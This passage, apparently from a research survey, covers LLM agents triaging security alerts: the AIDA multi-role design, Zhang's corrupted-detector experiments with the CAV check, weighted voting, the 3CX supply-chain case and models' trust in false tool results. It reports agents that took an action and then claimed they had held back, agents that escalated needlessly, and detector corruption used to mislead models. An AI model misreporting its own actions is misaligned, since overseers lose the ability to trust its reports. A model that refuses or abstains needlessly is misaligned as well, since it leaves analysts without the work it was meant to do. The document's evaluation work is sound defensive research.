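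1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The program, called the Executor, runs them and writes each result into a ledger that keeps every earlier entry. It records an empty result differently from a search that failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict, cites the ledger entries that support it and states its confidence. If it has used all five searches, it has to commit on the evidence it has.
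3. The Adversary sees the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that some specific missing evidence could change it. It can also agree.
4. The Judge compares the verdict and the objection with the ledger. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. Dismissal requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.
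5. If something important is missing, the Judge names it and sends the case back to the Strategist with a fresh allowance of searches. After three rounds the Judge has to decide.

In one case, the alert was for a successful login to an employee's mailbox. The Strategist found seven such logins from one internal address within three minutes and concluded with 0.95 confidence that a script was using stolen credentials. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program produces the same pattern when it reconnects. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

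On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless alerts. It sent 18.4% of alerts to humans, close to the 18.0% a perfect agent would have sent. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents. AIDA caught 86 of the 91 attacks Direct-Prompt had missed, and 23 of the 26 all five earlier designs had missed.

AIDA escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, analysts in a SOC where attacks are rare would receive about 235 false alarms a day from 20,000 daily alerts.

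AIDA also searched differently, averaging 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation. It found at least one record for every attack alert and got an empty result in only 10 of the 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the other designs. Four of those 10 investigations ended in a wrong dismissal, so empty searches were still a warning sign.

### Which part of AIDA did the work?

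The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times and was right every time. All 31 reversals changed an escalation to a dismissal, so the Adversary and the Judge prevented false alarms but never caught an attack that the Strategist had dismissed. The low miss rate therefore came from the Strategist's own verdicts. Every case ended in the first round, so the option of sending a case back had no effect on the result.

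The team removed roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks:

| Roles in use | Attacks missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system. Separate judgement seems to help, because false alarms rose from one to nine when the Adversary made the final decision. But using an Adversary as well as a Judge had no significant benefit in the experiment, and the version without the Adversary used less than half as many tokens.

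Much of the improvement may come from the Strategist's instructions. It is told that dismissal is the higher-stakes decision and that, for scanning alerts, the alert text may be the only evidence. It is also told to try other search terms when results are sparse. None of the ablations tests these instructions separately from the ledger and the other changes. Before building a system with three roles, a SOC could add similar instructions to its existing agent and rerun the test to see how much they help.

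AIDA's accuracy also depended on the model it used. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small model from 2026 that anyone can download, it made the same number of each kind of error on the 300 alerts as it did with GPT-4.1. It missed 21 of the 54 attacks with OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B, from August 2025, and 49 with Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024.

### The limits of one scenario

The comparison between AIDA and the other designs uses a single intrusion. Two kinds of web scanning produced 220 of its 225 attack alerts, so the instruction about scanning alerts suits this test unusually well. The team also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same intrusion. The two-rule script described in the previous section would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, fewer of each than AIDA.

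A scan can also raise dozens of alerts, and an analyst needs to see only a few of them to discover it. Direct-Prompt missed 40% of the attack alerts but escalated 134 others from the same intrusion, so the SOC would almost certainly have noticed. Steps that raise fewer alerts give analysts fewer chances to notice the attack. AIDA missed all three alerts from the scan for network services and one of the two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. These are too few alerts to estimate a miss rate, but AIDA's success on web scans, where it caught 217 of 220 attack alerts, is little evidence of how it handles such steps.

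Three of AIDA's seven misses may have been unavoidable, because the same log lines, apart from the time and process number, also appeared in harmless activity.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second AIT scenario, with 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. For the one it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles accepted the result as complete. These results are encouraging, but the team didn't run the other five designs on this scenario, and both scenarios come from the same collection.

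### Newer models

The team ran the five standard designs only on GPT-4.1, and there is reason to expect newer models to do better. In SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of investigation questions and GPT-5 on only 0.4%. They also found that older models did much better when told to reason before each action, while GPT-5 gained little because it already does so. A ranking of designs based on GPT-4.1 may therefore not hold for later models.

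Agents still wrongly dismiss some alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 in November 2026 on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and Gemini 4 received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. It cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack.

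Canale counted lost attacks as well as closed alerts, which ALERT-BENCH does not do. Of the 39 attacks the detection software found, 12 were left with no open alert. When Gemini 4 could search with tools, it closed 18 of 46 attack alerts (39%) and lost 9 of the 39 attacks, but let through 9.3 false alarms a day. The environment is simulated and the numbers are small. Gemini 4 also ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one. Still, the 36% to 39% of attack alerts closed is close to Direct-Prompt's 40% on a very different test.

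In a later version, safety came largely from the system around the model, where a fixed rule made a large difference. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The system also combined signals better before passing them to the model. Over three simulated periods, 25 detected attacks depended on the model's decisions, and none was lost. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events in those periods, but each of those attacks had another alert that reached an analyst. Over three new periods, 4 of 23 attacks were lost.

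Other tests show the opposite error, flagging harmless alerts. In *SecAlertBench*, 16 models judged 8,322 real alerts from three large companies using the alert text alone. On average, they caught 79.7% of attacks but flagged 44.1% of harmless alerts. The GPT-4.1 agents in ALERT-BENCH never escalated more than 7% of harmless alerts. Whether a model flags too many alerts or too few evidently depends on the alerts and the set-up as well as the model, so a SOC can't assume that an agent that is cautious in one test will be cautious on the SOC's own data.

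An agent can be so cautious that it saves no work. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) used an older set of AIT logs and an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Their system always began with a summary of the network logs, then let the model choose from a set of prepared searches. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, identified the attack in all 100 runs on the attack logs, but answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on harmless logs, which would send all of those harmless cases to a human. Without the searches, it answered "uncertain" every time on both the attack and the harmless logs. The runs repeated one attack and one quiet half-hour, so the figures don't give a general miss rate.

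Agents also often fail to collect enough evidence. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 370 investigations of long, stealthy intrusions, with varying amounts of logging. It counted only the attacker's actions that the available logs could prove. On average, agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of these actions, but their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%.

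Agents using GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, did much better in a test by the security vendor Legion Security. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) hid 74 kinds of attack in the records of simulated companies, along with innocent activity that looked suspicious. The agents reported 91% to 96% of the expected findings, depending on their design. But 28% to 39% of the addresses and other indicators they listed as signs of the attack were wrong. A SOC that automatically blocked everything on such a list would block a lot of legitimate traffic. The design in which a second instance of the model criticised the draft report had the same problem.

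That test shows where a current agent tends to stop investigating too soon, but it can't show how often GPT-5.5 would dismiss a real attack, because every case was one. In a fraud that diverted invoices through ordinary-looking emails over several weeks, the agents reported only 38% to 75% of the expected findings. They did little better when a departing employee copied files with a valid account. Amouyal and colleagues found that in the slow attacks, agents usually noticed the first suspicious event but failed to trace what followed days later in other logs.

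## What does an agent do when its detection tools contradict each other?

A security operations center usually runs several detection tools over the same activity, and they don't always agree. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, created such conflicts by falsifying the output of up to three of four detectors, then asked small open models for a verdict. The models that erred mostly abstained when one detector was wrong, but they adopted the false answer about half the time when three were wrong in the same way.

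### Four detectors, up to three of them wrong

Zhang used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset whose labelling errors Engelen and colleagues had documented. Each case is one flow, roughly a single network connection, and belongs to one of six families: harmless traffic, denial of service from one machine (DoS), denial of service from many (DDoS), port scanning, password guessing, or traffic from an infected machine.

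Four detectors judged each flow:

- a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees (99.997% accurate on untouched data);
- XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it (99.998%);
- a single shallow decision tree, standing in for hand-written detection rules (99.3%);
- an isolation forest, which learned only from harmless traffic and can answer only "benign" or "anomalous" (81.3%).

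Zhang corrupted detectors by replacing their output with false reports. Every corrupted detector reported attacks as benign, and when a flow was harmless, they all reported the same randomly chosen attack. Identical false answers are the hardest case for an agent that looks for agreement. Under persistent corruption, the same detectors stayed wrong for a whole block of flows, as a hijacked or outdated tool might. Under sporadic corruption, Zhang chose which detectors to corrupt again for each flow, to imitate temporary faults.

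Each detector also reports a confidence score. In the main experiment, a false output had a score typical of that detector's correct answers, so the score didn't help identify false outputs. In a separate experiment, Zhang set the scores of false outputs to fixed values between 0.5 and 0.99.

The main models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, from September 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024. Some experiments added the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. Much stronger models have since appeared. Each model received a table showing each detector's type, training data, output and confidence, and then named a family or abstained. The models couldn't run searches, so the experiments cover only the last step of an agent's loop, where the agent reconciles the evidence it has.

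### What the models did

The table below gives the share of correct verdicts, with the follow rate in brackets. Ranges cover persistent and sporadic corruption. Each model judged 210 flows per condition, 35 from each family.

| Who decides | No detector corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 64–72% (2%) | 29–34% (17–19%) | 7–8% (49–52%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 50–54% (0%) | 16–21% (7–10%) | 0% (39–40%) |
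| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning step by step | 100% | 69% (5–11%) | 32–39% (24–30%) | 10–13% (56–61%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step | 99% | 86–88% (0–1%) | 35–42% (17–19%) | 2% (50–56%) |
| Majority vote, no model | 100% | 71–72% (28–29%) | 28–31% (69–72%) | 0% (100%) |

One corrupted detector cut the accuracy of the two models to between 50% and 72% when they answered directly. Nearly all of this loss came from abstentions, which Zhang counts as errors. Qwen and the majority vote had similar accuracy, but the vote adopted the false label on more than a quarter of flows, while Qwen did so on only 2%. A SOC would much prefer Qwen's errors, which take up some of an analyst's time, to the vote's, many of which are missed attacks.

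Most of those abstentions were needless. The majority vote also did badly, probably because the weak isolation forest often gave the same answer as the corrupted detector and produced a tie. But a vote weighted by the confidence each detector reported was right 99% of the time, so the table contained enough information to decide.

When three of the four detectors are corrupted, their false answers carry normal confidence, so the table looks the same as when three are right and one is wrong. Nobody could reliably tell these cases apart from the table alone. The sensible response is to abstain, so an accuracy of 13% or less is no surprise. The serious failure is the high follow rate, since Qwen, answering directly, adopted the false label on 49% of flows under persistent corruption. Even if it accepted every false alarm among the 35 harmless flows, it must have called at least 68 of the 175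 attacks harmless.

Step-by-step reasoning helped Llama a great deal when one detector was wrong. When three were wrong, it raised the follow rate of both models.

In their written reasons, the models mostly counted detectors. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, they cited a conflict between tools in 94% of their reasons, even when three of the four tools agreed. When they adopted a false label, they cited the number of tools that supported it in 95% of their reasons. A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, altered models' answers by intervening on their internal states and found that the stated verdict could change afterwards to match. In Zhang's experiment, though, the models' behaviour fits their reasons, since the follow rate rose with the number of corrupted detectors.

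### Disagreement without any corruption

Detectors also disagree when they are all working as designed. Zhang collected 300 flows on which this happened. When Llama answered directly, it abstained on 63% of them and got 37% right. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell to 23%. A fixed rule and a vote weighted by each detector's measured reliability both got at least 99% right.

The three detectors that name a family disagreed on only 0.67% of flows, or about 2,400 a day if the dataset's 1.79 million flows are spread evenly over its five days. A model that abstained on 63% of these conflicts would send about 1,500 a day to analysts, and needless escalations on that scale can contribute to overloading a SOC.

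### The effect of one confident wrong detector

Zhang tested a model with one corrupted detector and found that higher reported confidence made the model abstain more often but did not make it more likely to believe the detector. The rate at which it followed the wrong detector never exceeded 9%, whatever the confidence. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 1% of flows when the wrong detector reported a confidence of 0.5, and on 13% when it reported 0.99. The model abstained on 25% to 34% when the wrong detector reported the near-certain values that detectors normally report when they are right.

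The larger Qwen2.5 14B did no better, abstaining more than the 7B model at every level, on 29% to 48% of flows. An attacker who controlled a single detector would therefore have struggled to make these models accept a false result, but could easily have made them pass flows to people.

### Measuring the conflict

A system can measure disagreement before it asks a model anything. Zhang's measure is

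C = 1 − (largest share of tools supporting one answer).

| How four tools divide | Largest share | C |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 4/4 | 0 |
| Three against one | 3/4 | 0.25 |
| Two against two | 2/4 | 0.5 |
| Two agree, the others each differ | 2/4 | 0.5 |

The isolation forest can't identify the type of attack, so an "anomalous" result from it counts as support for every attack family. If the random forest and XGBoost report DoS, the isolation forest reports "anomalous", and the decision tree reports "benign", then three of the four tools support DoS and C is 0.25.

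C is calculated without the tools' confidence scores, because whoever corrupts a tool controls the confidence it reports. C measures how divided the tools are, but not which of them is wrong. It is 0.25 when one corrupted detector disagrees with three working ones, and also when one working detector disagrees with three corrupted ones. If all four were wrong in the same way, C would be 0.

### Adding evidence the tools can't change

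Zhang built a system called Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV) around this measure. It first gives every detector an equal vote, then compares the result with evidence that the corrupted detectors can't influence.

That evidence comes from the flow's own measurements. CAV looks up the most similar flows in a reference collection of up to 20,000 labelled examples per family, and gives each family a trust score:

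trust score of a family = distance to the nearest example of any other family ÷ distance to the nearest example of that family.

Suppose a flow lies 2 units from the nearest DoS example and 6 units from the nearest harmless one, with every other family further away. DoS scores 6 ÷ 2 = 3, and harmless traffic scores 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. A score above 1 means the flow resembles that family more than any other.

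CAV then works in three steps:

1. It accepts the vote, without calling a language model, if C is no higher than 0.25 and the trust scores support the same answer.
2. Otherwise it takes a closer look. This happens if C exceeds 0.25, if another family has the highest trust score, or if the winning answer scores below 1.
3. In the closer look, a fixed rule takes the two leading candidates and returns the one with the higher trust score, provided that score exceeds 1. If neither qualifies, it abstains. In the other version of CAV, a language model reads the detectors' outputs, C and the trust scores, and decides.

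The gate at 0.25 keeps a single dissenting detector from triggering the closer look. With three detectors corrupted, C is usually no higher than 0.25, so the gate alone would accept the false answer, but the trust score catches these cases. The gate mainly saves money, since the fixed rule made the same decisions in the test with any threshold from 0 to 0.5.

| Who decides | No detector corrupted | One | Two | Three |
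|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV with the fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| CAV with Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| CAV with Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |
| Nearest example alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed rule never adopted a false label. With three detectors corrupted, it erred only by abstaining on flows where the trust score supported neither leading candidate. CAV needed the model for 0.7% of clean flows, 54% of flows with one corrupted detector, and 100% with two or three.

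As the last row shows, taking the family of the nearest example was right on every flow in the test, so on this data a SOC would have needed neither the vote nor the model. The experiment shows that good independent evidence can lead to a correct verdict despite corrupted tools. It is a much weaker test of how well CAV would work with the imperfect evidence a real SOC has.

The models also misread the check. In an earlier version of CAV, they adopted the false label on 307 flows sent for closer inspection. The trust score favoured the right family every time, yet 88% of the models' written reasons cited the check as support for the wrong family. Kawada and Kellis found a related failure in twelve models on logic problems. Models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

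Zhang then reworded the check as a plain result, such as "supports DoS", and made the model restate the supported family before giving its verdict. With these changes, Qwen got every flow right and Llama got 94% to 100% right. Zhang made the changes in response to failures in the same test, and so treats the improvement as a hypothesis to test on new data.

### Weighting tools by their accuracy

An equal vote seems wasteful when one detector is nearly perfect and another is wrong on almost a fifth of flows. Statistics offers a way to give better tools more influence. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate a result that Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982: for a choice between two answers, the best rule gives a tool that is right with probability p the weight

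log(p ÷ (1 − p)).

A tool's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the tool is right. A 90% accurate tool has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. A 99% accurate tool has odds of 99 to 1 and a weight of 4.60. A tool that is right half the time has a weight of zero.

Suppose two tools that are each 90% accurate report an attack, while a 99% accurate tool reports that the activity is harmless. If each report is weighted by the log-odds of the tool's accuracy, the two attack reports have a weight of 2.197 each, or 4.39 together, and the harmless report has a weight of 4.60. The weighted result is that the activity is harmless, whereas a majority vote would have concluded that it was an attack. The margin is so small that the 99% accurate tool has only about a 55% chance of being right, so this is a good case for further investigation. A third 90% accurate tool reporting an attack would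 raise the weight for an attack to 6.59 and reverse the result.

The rule is optimal only if, among other conditions, both answers are equally likely beforehand. This is far from true in a SOC, but adding a term for the rate of attacks corrects for it. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, that term is −9.21. Even if all three tools in the example reported an attack, their combined score of 8.99 would leave the chance of a real attack at about 45%.

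The rule also requires that the tools' true accuracies are known and that their errors are independent. If the two 90% tools use the same threat feed and always make the same mistakes, the second adds no information, so their combined weight should be 2.20 instead of 4.39.

### How corrupted tools earned the highest weights

A SOC can measure each tool's accuracy on old, labelled data, but those figures can't be used to tell whether someone has since tampered with a tool. In Zhang's experiment, weighting detectors by reliability measured this way gave 98% accuracy with one detector corrupted, 53% to 55% with two, and 7% with three. Weighting by past accuracy makes matters worse if the best tools are the ones that fail. Zhang capped log-odds weights at 8. Based on their accuracy on clean data, the random forest and XGBoost would each get a weight of 8, the decision tree 4.95 and the isolation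 forest 1.47. An attacker who corrupted the first two would control 16 of the total weight of about 22.4.

The agent can also keep re-estimating each tool's accuracy from recent data. That data is unlabelled, so the agent can use the Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, which infers accuracy from how the tools agree with one another. The method estimates the correct answers from the tools' outputs, scores each tool against those estimates, gives higher-scoring tools more weight, and repeats until the scores stop changing much.

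This works well when one tool is persistently wrong. The other three repeatedly contradict it, so its score falls and the method soon ignores it. Accuracy in that condition was 100%.

The method fails when two tools give identical false answers. The corrupted pair agrees on every flow, while the two working detectors occasionally differ, so the corrupted pair looks more reliable. The method then gives the pair's answers more weight in the next round of guesses, which raises its score again. Accuracy was 45% when the same two detectors stayed corrupted. When the corruption was sporadic, accuracy was 84%, because the corrupted pair kept changing and no pair agreed on every flow.

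*Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for labelling data with many imperfect rules, gives an extreme example of the same failure. Five rules always give the same label and are right half the time, while five others make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A method that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the first five are 100% accurate and the other five are 50% accurate.

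The first version of CAV used re-estimated weights, which undermined the check. With two detectors persistently corrupted, only 58% of flows went to the closer look, and the correct family was among the two leading candidates for only 60% of those, so the check often could not confirm it. With equal weights, every flow got the closer look, and the correct family was among the top two for 99.5% of them. This change raised the fixed rule's accuracy from 77% to 100%.

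Combining the tools' answers into a single probability can mislead a model in the same way. In a pilot, Zhang showed the models this probability, and when three detectors were corrupted, the models followed the false majority on nearly every flow. The probability looked like new evidence but came entirely from the corrupted outputs.

### When the check itself is wrong

CAV relies more on the check than on the detectors, so Zhang tested what happens when the check is wrong. With 5% to 30% of the reference examples mislabelled, the nearest example alone was right between 90% and 59% of the time. When no more than one detector was corrupted, CAV's accuracy fell with the check's, even on flows where all four detectors were right. Under the same conditions, counting the check as a fifth vote kept accuracy at 98% or higher.

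When three detectors were corrupted, the fifth voter was outnumbered. CAV with a language model was right 52% to 81% of the time, depending on how many reference labels were wrong, while the five-way vote was right 7% to 27% of the time. The better design therefore depends on how many tools are likely to fail together. A SOC whose products share a supplier or a data feed has more reason to let the check overrule them.

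The language model contributed little when the check was accurate. With two corrupted detectors, the fixed rule beat it by 8 to 11 percentage points. The model did better only with three corrupted detectors, and the only statistically clear gain was 8 points, for Qwen under sporadic corruption. When the check was wrong, the fixed rule was safer because it abstained on 87% to 92% of those flows, while Qwen nearly always adopted the check's wrong answer.

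The corruption was also simpler than a real attack would be, because Zhang changed the detectors' outputs but not the traffic. An attacker who disguises the traffic can also cause errors in the check, which uses the same measurements as three of the detectors. A wholly new kind of attack would resemble none of the labelled examples, so the fixed rule could at best abstain.

### Larger and newer models

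Zhang tested no model above 14 billion parameters. Tests outside security suggest that larger models differ widely in how they handle conflicting sources. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented cases in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. When the researchers swapped the two records, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, from 2026, always switched to the source that now had the better record. The swap shifted the choices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 33 percentage points and those of GPT-5.4 by 6. All three models could nearly always identify the better record.

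Some of these models' choices also depend on whether reports come from the same observation. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 75 points, and GPT-6 Sol's by 42, when two reports came from separate observations rather than the same one. A model that recognizes shared origins might avoid being misled when several tools repeat one error, but only if it can find out where each tool gets its data.

Newer agents may also make the opposite mistake to Zhang's models and reach a decision when they should abstain. *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), pairs each task with a nearly identical version in which the agent ought to stop. In one such version, a file's own data gives its version as 2024 while an official register gives 2025. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories. On average, the 17 models handled both versions correctly in about 28% of the pairs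 in this category, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 40%. They usually completed the ordinary task but failed to stop in the altered one. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), which uses unanswerable questions, most models rarely abstained without reason, but OpenAI's o1, from 2024, abstained on only 66% of the questions where it should have.

The set-up may explain much of this contrast. Zhang's models saw the contradiction laid out in a table, with abstention listed as an option, while the agents in *AgentAbstain* met it partway through a task they had been told to finish. A security agent works in conditions closer to the second, so a SOC shouldn't assume that its agent will be as hesitant as Qwen or Llama.

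The most recent models still have trouble with unreliable reports. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents on computer tasks in which other agents supply misleading or outdated information, such as a claim that a broken deployment is healthy. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 66.8% of individual checks, but it completed only 18.6% of the hard tasks. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to high improved its result by only 1.7 percentage points. The tasks also involve locked resources and changing systems, so contradictions account for only part of the difficulty.

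### A test protocol

A test of how an agent handles conflicting tools has to separate conflicts the agent could settle with available evidence, where abstaining wastes an analyst's time, from conflicts it couldn't, where abstaining is correct. Zhang's accuracy figure counts every abstention as an error, so it can't distinguish the two.

1. **Build paired cases.** Take an alert on which the tools disagree and make sure that some record the agent can retrieve, such as the raw traffic, settles the matter. Then make a second version without that record. Two analysts should confirm independently that the first version supports a verdict and the second doesn't.
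2. **Vary the conflict.** Make none, one, two, three and then all of the tools wrong. Use both identical and differing false answers, persistent and sporadic faults, and low and high reported confidence. Include the SOC's own past disagreements, which may look quite unlike the invented ones.
3. **Shuffle the order of the tools.** As Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) found in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, open models of up to 14 billion parameters were generally more accurate when the correct source came last in the prompt.
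4. **Run simple rules on the same cases.** A majority vote, a weighted vote and the independent check alone show whether the agent adds anything. Measure the check's own error rate, then repeat some cases with the check giving a wrong result.
5. **Read the action log as well as the answer.** In 2.6% of the runs in which an agent should have stopped, Liu and colleagues found that it had acted first and then claimed to have held back. A security agent could isolate a server and then report that the evidence was too contradictory to act on.

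Each result then belongs in one of six cells:

| What the agent does | Evidence can settle the conflict | Evidence can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right verdict | Correct resolution | Lucky guess |
| Gives the wrong verdict | Error | Unsupported error |
| Abstains | Needless abstention | Justified abstention |

The tester divides each count by the number of cases in its own column. Over 100 pairs, an agent that always abstains would score 100% for justified abstention, but 100% for needless abstention and 0% for correct resolution. An agent that always gives a verdict, and is right whenever the case can be settled, would score 100% for correct resolution but 0% for justified abstention. A single score combining correct resolutions and justified abstentions would give both agents 50%.

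Wrong verdicts also need to be split into dismissed attacks and false alarms, because their consequences differ so much. Under this scheme, Llama resolved 37% of the 300 natural disagreements correctly and abstained needlessly on 63%, with almost no wrong verdicts. A SOC can estimate the extra work by multiplying the needless-abstention rate by the number of resolvable conflicts it sees. If it receives 20,000 alerts a day and 5% of them contain resolvable conflicts, Llama's rate would add 630 escalations a day.

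## Does an agent trust some sources more than they deserve?

On 22 March 2023, SentinelOne's endpoint security software began blocking a desktop phone app made by 3CX, a supplier with more than 600,000 customers. SentinelOne (2023) reported a spike in behavioural detections, which respond to what a program does when it runs. The detections were correct, because attackers had put malicious code into the app before 3CX released it. But some customers, and 3CX itself, took them for false alarms, and a week passed before the attack became public.

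*3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) describes that week on 3CX's customer forum. Customers found that they were all getting the same warning about the same version of the app, concluded that SentinelOne's product had a fault, and made exceptions so that the app could run. But they had all installed the same poisoned update, which would also explain the identical warnings. On 28 March, a 3CX support worker advised them to contact SentinelOne. The next day CrowdStrike (2023), another security company, reported that the signed app was contacting the attackers' servers and installing more malware. In a few cases, the attackers were themselves typing commands on victims' machines.

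In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, explained the delay. He said that internet phone apps often set off antivirus alerts, and that none of the engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged the app when 3CX uploaded it. 3CX scanned the app again a few days later with the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), which relays an interview with The Register.

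| Evidence available before 29 March | Pointed towards | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature on the app | Harmless | The file had passed through 3CX's release process |
| Clean VirusTotal scan | Harmless | No engine there recognised the file as malware |
| Earlier false alarms about phone apps | Harmless | Similar alerts had often been wrong |
| SentinelOne's behavioural alerts | Malicious | The running program was behaving like malware |

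Galea doesn't mention the signature, but an automated investigation would probably check it early. A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. If attackers tamper with a program before its maker signs it, the tampered version and a clean version both have valid signatures. A valid signature is then equally likely whether or not the program is malicious, so it should have a weight of zero under the log-odds weighting described in the previous section. But signature checks may have an excellent record on ordinary malware, and an agent that relies on that record would still give the signature a high weight.

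Signatures failed to reveal malware twice in this attack. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* traces the intrusion to 2022, when an employee installed a trading program called X_TRADER on a personal computer. The installer came from the maker's own website and had a valid signature, but it contained malware. The attackers stole the employee's 3CX login and eventually reached the machines that build the Windows and macOS apps. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reported that 3CX had at first told customers that nobody had directly breached its development environment and that a bundled library was at fault. An agent might reasonably treat a supplier's statement as authoritative, but this one was wrong.

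These were human misjudgements, and the case can't show how often an agent would repeat them. Three experiments from 2026 measure how readily language models accept a source. Only *Trusting the Tool* involves security work, and its models audit code instead of triaging alerts.

### False results from familiar tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models from 2025 and 2026 three tools and altered what the tools returned. The tools were web search, another language model that summarised documents, and a tool that ran code for arithmetic. In the largest test, each model answered 418 factual questions by searching the web, and the team rewrote the search results to contain a believable wrong answer. For example, a model asked to name the German chancellor would find pages naming Olaf Scholz, who had already left office.

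| Tool | Follow rate | Follow rate on items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of this trust is reasonable. A model should prefer a search result on a fact that changes often, because its own knowledge may be out of date. The last column matters more because it covers only questions that the model could answer correctly unaided. A false search result replaced the right answer to these questions more than half the time. Several models named a monkey, Albert II, as the first animal to orbit the Earth, though all 14 gave the correct answer, the dog Laika, without searching.

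The follow rate for web search ranged from 41.1% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano. Four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, all from 2026) followed the false results about half the time on a subset of the questions, so size alone hadn't solved the problem, though stronger models have since appeared. The average follow rate fell sharply, to 12.6%, when the planted answer was absurd, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor.

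These percentages can't serve as estimates for a SOC. A security agent doesn't already know whether last night's login was legitimate, so it has less reason to doubt a false result than a model asked about Laika. But it can usually consult other logs, whereas these models mostly had one tool per question. The finding most likely to carry over is that a believable error is much more dangerous than an obvious one. When models answered questions about a long document through another model's report, they followed false claims 94.7% of the time, which matters for systems in which one agent reads the logs and reports to a second.

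Yang and colleagues then tried several remedies. The table shows averages for six of the models, given different instructions.

| Added instruction | Search accuracy with true results | Follow rate, search | Follow rate, summaries | Follow rate, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicts with further tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
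| Tell the user about conflicts | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing results with prior knowledge lowered the follow rate most for search, but it also made models less likely to accept true results. Checking with more tool calls did not reduce accuracy and is the better starting point for a SOC, where prior knowledge is of little use. It had little effect on search, probably because the extra searches used the same corrupted tool. An agent that checks a reputation feed by querying it again has the same problem.

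Reliability labels on sources had even less effect. Although told to take the labels into account, models followed search results labelled "Low" reliability 70.3% of the time and those labelled "High" 74.9% of the time. With numerical labels, the rates were 71.5% for a score of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. A SOC that writes "this feed is often wrong" into its agent's instructions can't assume, without testing, that the warning will have much effect.

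Further training didn't reliably fix the problem either. The most consistent method rewarded models for preferring answers that resisted false results over answers that accepted them, and it lowered the follow rate by only 1 to 5 percentage points in three open models. Training on examples of models resisting false results raised the follow rate in two of the three.

### "Safe" reports and "unsafe" reports

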